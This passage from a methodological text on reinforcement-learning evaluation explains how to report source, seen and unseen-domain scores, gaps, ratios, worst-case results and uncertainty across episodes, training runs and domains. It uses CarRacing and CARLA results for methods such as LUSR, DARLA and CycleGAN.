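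If researchers consult the test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask them to state how they limited access to it and to label the results as oracle selection. Every check counts as a query, so checking 50 checkpoints for each of 20 settings makes 1,000 queries, even if the paper reports one score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention adding random noise to each answer, so that repeated queries reveal less about the test data.

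Oracle results are still useful for diagnosis. If no candidate does well even with oracle selection, a better selection rule won't help, and the researcher has to change the training or try other candidates. If a good candidate exists but training-domain validation misses it, the researcher needs to improve the selection rule. Comparing an oracle result with a baseline is fair only if the baseline had the same access to the test domain.

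## How should source, seen and unseen scores be reported together?

How a researcher presents the scores can change which method looks best, even when the test domains have been kept out of training and tuning. In CarRacing, DARLA (with β = 30) scores highest in the source domain, LUSR has the highest average in the unseen domains, and CycleGAN's score drops the least from source to unseen domains.

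### What the source score is for

A low score in a target domain can mean that the agent failed to transfer or that it never learned the task. In the CARLA experiment by Xing and colleagues, CycleGAN and CURL both did badly at noon, but their source scores, from the evening, show different problems. CycleGAN had done just as badly there, so it had never learned to drive well, while CURL had driven well and failed to transfer.

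More training might have helped CycleGAN in CARLA, but CURL's problem was in its representation. The CARLA agents trained for only 50,000 steps, and Xing and colleagues note that CycleGAN's policy learns less efficiently because its input is whole images instead of short codes. In CarRacing, it scored about 700 after 10 million steps.

The source score is a poor predictor of scores in other domains. DARLA outscores LUSR in the source domain by 851 to 805, but it scores below zero in three of the six target domains, while LUSR scores at least 679 in all six.

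### One set of results, several winners

In the table summarising the CarRacing scores, the gap is the source score minus the average score on the two unseen domains, C1 and C2, and the ratio is that average divided by the source score.

| Method | Source | Seen average | Unseen average | Average of all seven | Gap | Ratio | Worst unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 805 | 799 | 740 | 783 | 65 | 0.92 | 679 |
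| DARLA (β = 30) | 851 | 380 | 367 | 444 | 484 | 0.43 | −73 |
| VAE-Embedding | 817 | 402 | 464 | 479 | 353 | 0.57 | 333 |
| CURL | 749 | 107 | −91 | 142 | 840 | −0.12 | −113 |
| CycleGAN | 709 | 709 | 694 | 705 | 16 | 0.98 | 672 |

A pooled average of all seven domains distorts LUSR's results only a little, because LUSR did fairly well everywhere. But the encoder trained on images from five of the seven domains, so those five dominate the average. An agent that scored 800 in each of them and zero in C1 and C2 would still average 571. The imbalance was larger in Choi and colleagues' tests, which had 30 seen targets and 10 unseen ones. Their method led EmbCLIP by 21 points on the unseen targets, but the lead would have shrunk to 9 if they had averaged all 40 together.

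A pooled average makes sense if its weights match the conditions in which people will use the agent. Felix and Yanase write the success rate in use as

$$G = p_{\text{seen}}\,G_{\text{seen}} + p_{\text{unseen}}\,G_{\text{unseen}}$$

where $p_{\text{seen}}$ and $p_{\text{unseen}}$ are the shares of situations that the training data did and did not cover. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time in seen situations and 10% of the time in unseen ones. A benchmark with 20% unseen situations would give it 74%, but in a home where 80% of situations are unseen it would succeed 26% of the time. Felix and Yanase expect the unseen share to be large, because a robot meets many situations that are individually rare. They plan to weight their held-out conditions by how often each occurs in a sample of real requests.

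Few researchers have such a sample. Reporting the groups separately lets readers apply their own weights, as they can with the 32.9% and 7.2% that Xiao and colleagues combined into a score of 22.3%.

A random policy has a generalisation gap of about zero, as Kirk and colleagues point out, because it does equally badly everywhere. CycleGAN's gap in CARLA is 0.3 points for a similar reason. A method can also reduce its gap just by doing worse in the source domain.

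Kirk and colleagues nevertheless describe a case for preferring a small gap. If method A has a higher test score than method B but a much larger gap, someone taking an agent into a new setting might choose B because its performance there should be easier to predict. In CarRacing, that reasoning would favour CycleGAN, whose gap is 16 points against LUSR's 65. But LUSR's worst score is 679 and CycleGAN's is 672, so even someone concerned only with the worst score would gain nothing by choosing CycleGAN. The argument also holds only if a small gap in the tested domains predicts a small gap in others. Kirk and colleagues suggest using the gap to choose between methods with similar test scores, or when predictability matters more than the average score.

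The transfer ratio makes it easier to compare tasks with different scoring scales, but it doesn't show how well an agent performed. At noon in CARLA, CycleGAN's ratio is 1.00 and LUSR's is 1.04, although CycleGAN scored 334 and LUSR scored 1,176. CycleGAN's drives lasted about 17 seconds on average in all three conditions, compared with 47 to 57 seconds for LUSR. An episode ends when the car crashes, leaves its lane, arrives or runs out of time, so CycleGAN's car probably crashed or left its lane early in every condition.

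Ratios can also exaggerate small differences and shrink large ones. In C1, CycleGAN beat LUSR by 37 points, and their ratios are 1.01 and 0.84. In C2, LUSR won by 129 points, but the ratios are 0.99 and 0.95.

A ratio above 1 may mean only that the target domain is easier. LUSR's ratio in hard rain was 1.13, but Xing and colleagues ran just ten episodes, so this could also be due to chance. One check is to compare the score with that of an agent trained in the target domain, as Mees and colleagues did in CALVIN.

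The ratio of target to source score can also mislead when both scores are negative. A source score of −50 and a target score of −100 give a ratio of 2, although the agent did worse in the target domain. Researchers can avoid most such cases by subtracting a random policy's score from both numbers, so that zero means no skill. The CarRacing results do not include a random policy's score.

Finally, a ratio can't show how an agent failed. At noon in CARLA, VAE-Embedding's ratio was 0.61 and DARLA's was 0.23, but the two agents failed in different ways. VAE-Embedding's average drive grew from 385 steps to 744, close to the limit of 800. Xing and colleagues observed that its car drove much more slowly in the target domains and often ran out of time. DARLA's average drive shrank from 342 steps to 134, probably because its drives were ending in crashes or lane departures. Reporting the length of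 each drive alongside the score makes this difference visible.

**Harmonic mean.** Xian and colleagues use the harmonic mean to combine accuracy on seen and unseen classes in image recognition:

$$H = \frac{2\,S\,U}{S + U}$$

If the seen score $S$ is 0.9 and the unseen score $U$ is 0.1, their arithmetic mean is 0.5 but their harmonic mean is only 0.18. In the harmonic mean, a high score can't make up for a low one.

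The choice of mean changed the order of the methods in one of Xian and colleagues' tests, in which a program could assign each picture to any animal, including those it had trained on. DAP, an early method, recognised 88.7% of the seen animals and none of the unseen ones. SJE, a later method, recognised 74.6% of the seen animals and 11.3% of the unseen ones. The arithmetic mean puts DAP slightly ahead, by 44.4% to 43.0%, but the harmonic mean puts SJE ahead, by 19.6% to zero.

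The harmonic mean works for accuracies and success rates, which can't be negative, but it can fail when a return is negative. DARLA's scores of 851 in the source domain and −73 in C1 give a harmonic mean of about −160, which is lower than either score. The harmonic mean also treats the two groups as equally important and doesn't show which one was weak, since swapping the scores gives the same result.

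**Worst domain.** The lowest score matters most when success elsewhere can't make up for a failure, as with a car that drives well in nine kinds of weather but crashes in the tenth. DARLA's two unseen results were 807 and −73. Their average, 367, is close to neither, while the lowest score shows the failure.

The minimum score across domains is sensitive to chance and to the number of tests. Even if an agent is equally good in every domain, its lowest score will usually underestimate its ability. Testing in more domains can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a more thorough researcher may report a worse figure. One impossible domain can also give every method the same minimum.

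None of these measures can replace the individual scores. If there is room for only a few numbers, the best choices are the source score, the unseen average and the worst unseen score. Together they show whether the agent learned the task, how well it usually did in unseen domains and whether it failed badly in any of them. The average over seen targets belongs in a separate column.

### Episodes, training runs and domains

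Each method's unseen average in CarRacing rests on 300 episodes per domain, three training runs and two domains. These numbers limit different claims.

More episodes give a better estimate of how one trained agent performs in one domain. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, gives a 95% margin of error of about 30 points either way for a success rate near 50% measured over 10 episodes. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margin to about 10 points. Comparing two policies takes more episodes. According to *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 356 independent attempts per policy.

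Attempts are not always independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left. One dropped part can spoil several later jobs, so counting every job as a separate observation would make the result look more certain than it is. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or allowing for the dependence within it.

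More training runs show how much the result depends on chance in training. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026), a study of robot control, trained ten policies per condition and tested each in 128 environments. It uses the trained policy as its unit of analysis because all 128 of a policy's results come from the same training run. Even ten runs may be too few, and CarRacing had three. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, four kinds of confidence interval calculated from ten runs missed the true average. One common method needed about 20 runs to give accurate intervals, and estimating the average well took about 30.

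More domains show how much the result depends on where the researcher tested. Take one trained agent and $K$ domains chosen at random, with $m$ episodes in each. If the agent's true score varies between domains with standard deviation $\sigma_D$, and single episodes vary around it with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, then the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{K m}}$$

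Running more episodes in the same domains reduces the error from chance in individual attempts, but not the error from testing on only a few domains. Suppose the success rate has a standard deviation of 20 points between domains, and single attempts, which either succeed or fail, have one of about 50 points. With two domains and 100 episodes in each, the standard error is 14.6 points. Ten times as many episodes would reduce it only to 14.2, while spreading the original 200 episodes over 20 domains would reduce it to 5.7. Results also vary when the agent is retrained, and testing on more domains would not remove that variation.

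Published intervals often leave out the variation between domains. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on robot policies with memory, states that the uncertainty in its plots comes from the limited number of attempts and does not include variation across tasks.

### How much do k successes in k domains show?

Suppose a researcher draws $k$ domains at random from a population, and the agent succeeds in all of them. Success needs a definition here, such as keeping at least 80% of the source score. If the agent would fail in a share $q$ of the population, the probability of $k$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^k$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

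$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

With two domains the bound is 78%, so the agent could still fail in most domains in the population. With ten domains it is 26%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 domains with no failures.

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, gives a similar figure for ten trials. It calculates that ten successes in ten independent trials are compatible with a true success rate of 72% to 100%, so the failure rate could be as high as 28%. The two figures differ slightly because the paper uses another kind of interval.

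LUSR and CycleGAN both kept more than 80% of their source scores in C1 and C2. Even if Xing and colleagues had drawn those two domains at random, each method could fail in as many as 78% of other domains.

But the formula assumes that domains are drawn at random from a population, and they designed both domains deliberately. Choosing unusually hard domains makes an agent look too fragile, and choosing changes that the method was designed to handle makes it look too robust. No calculation on the scores can correct for this, because the scores don't show how the untested domains differ from the tested ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines its confidence intervals for average performance over a distribution of environments, and assumes that the researcher samples the test environments independently from that distribution.

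This is easy to arrange in a simulator. A researcher could define a range of colours and patterns for CarRacing, exclude those in the encoder's training images, and draw 59 domains at random from the rest. Testing three models for five episodes each per domain would take 885 episodes, compared with the 600 that Xing and colleagues ran in C1 and C2 for each method. Fifteen episodes per domain would be too few to settle some borderline cases, but the result would apply to the whole range.

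A bound on the success rate would not apply outside the range of conditions sampled. For example, success on 59 random shades of grass is no evidence about snow if the range did not include snow. *Physical AI* likewise warns that bounds on a success rate do not establish robustness when the distribution changes.

### Resampling by domain

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results with replacement and uses the variation in the average to calculate an interval. The uncertainty this interval covers depends on what they resample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends resampling training runs separately within each task. The set of tasks stays the same, so the interval shows how the score might change if someone trained the agents again and used the same tests, but not what might happen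 in other domains.

A researcher can include that uncertainty by drawing whole domains. For a test with $K$ domains, the researcher draws $K$ of them with replacement in each round, keeps all the scores from each one and computes the average. With only C1 and C2, a round can include C1 twice, C2 twice or each of them once.

| Domains drawn | Probability | LUSR | CycleGAN | LUSR's lead | DARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
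| C1 twice | 25% | 679 | 715 | −37 | −73 |
| C1 and C2 | 50% | 740 | 694 | 46 | 367 |
| C2 twice | 25% | 801 | 672 | 129 | 807 |

LUSR's lead over CycleGAN in average score depends on the mix of test domains, and CycleGAN would lead if more than 78% of them were like C1. LUSR scores far higher than DARLA in C1 but slightly lower in C2.

Two domains are too few for a bootstrap to give a trustworthy interval. A bootstrap assumes that drawing from the existing results resembles drawing from the population, and two results can't represent a varied population. Running it is still useful because it shows how few domains the ranking depends on.

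It is also best to compare methods in the same domains, so that a hard domain counts against all of them equally. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, describes a scheme where the researcher draws an environment at random and tries every policy there once before drawing the next. The researcher can then resample the differences between policies, as in the table's column for LUSR's lead.

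If the resampling also covers training runs, it must reflect which runs were tested in which domains. In CarRacing, the same three models drove in every domain, so a round that leaves out one model should leave it out everywhere. A badly trained model may do badly in all the domains, and drawing runs separately for each domain would treat those related failures as independent.

All this requires the score of each run in each domain, but results tables give only averages. Even the original researchers may not have the data. *Same Label, Different Interface* did not keep the outcomes for individual environments, so its intervals can reflect differences between trained policies but not the choice of test environments.

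### Unlike scores in one paper

Scores in the same paper may follow different selection rules. Xing and colleagues average their CarRacing scores over three trained models but report the best of three for CARLA. Unlike the CarRacing averages, which estimate what a typical training run produces, the CARLA scores estimate what someone gets by training three times and keeping the best model.

Reporting the best of three runs favours methods with erratic training. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose two methods have the same mean, but one has a standard deviation of 50 points and the other 200. Their reported scores would be about 42 and 169 points too high, so the more erratic method would appear to lead by about 127 points.

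The choice of which model to report can also distort the transfer ratio. Picking the model with the best source score tends to inflate the denominator, while picking by target score tends to inflate the numerator. LUSR's ratios above 1 in CARLA are therefore not comparable with its ratios in CarRacing. The simplest fix is to report the average over all runs in both experiments and put the best run in a separate column.

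### A filled-in report

*Physical AI* notes that robotics papers often give too little detail about the number of trials, the starting conditions, the definition of success, the uncertainty and how the robots failed. Papers on generalisation also need to state what exposure the agent had to each domain. *Benchmarking Interaction-Oriented Aerial Mobility across Heterogeneous Environments* does this well for flying agents, because it defines its seen and unseen splits and explains what each one measures.

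The table below puts these details next to the scores for LUSR in CarRacing.

| | Source: A1 | Seen targets: B1 to B4 | Unseen: C1 | Unseen: C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation stage | 100,000 images | 100,000 images from each | None | None |
| Policy stage | 10 million steps | None | None | None |
| What is held out | Nothing | New colours and patterns, from the policy only | A new combination of the changes in B1 to B4 | A new background colour |
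| Selection rule | Average of all three models; no stated rule for choosing settings | Same | Same | Same |
| Score | 805 | 804, 807, 803, 782 | 679 | 801 |
| Uncertainty | Three runs of 100 episodes; no interval with the scores | Same, in four hand-picked domains | Same, in one hand-picked domain | Same, in one hand-picked domain |
| Claim supported | The agent learned to drive in A1 | The policy transfers to four appearances that its encoder trained on | The agent kept 84% of its source score in this combination | The agent kept 99% of its source score with this colour |

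A version of the table for CycleGAN would need "not stated" for C1 and C2 in the representation row. CycleGAN's score of 715 in C1 would then support only the claim that the policy can drive there after a translator has changed how the images look.
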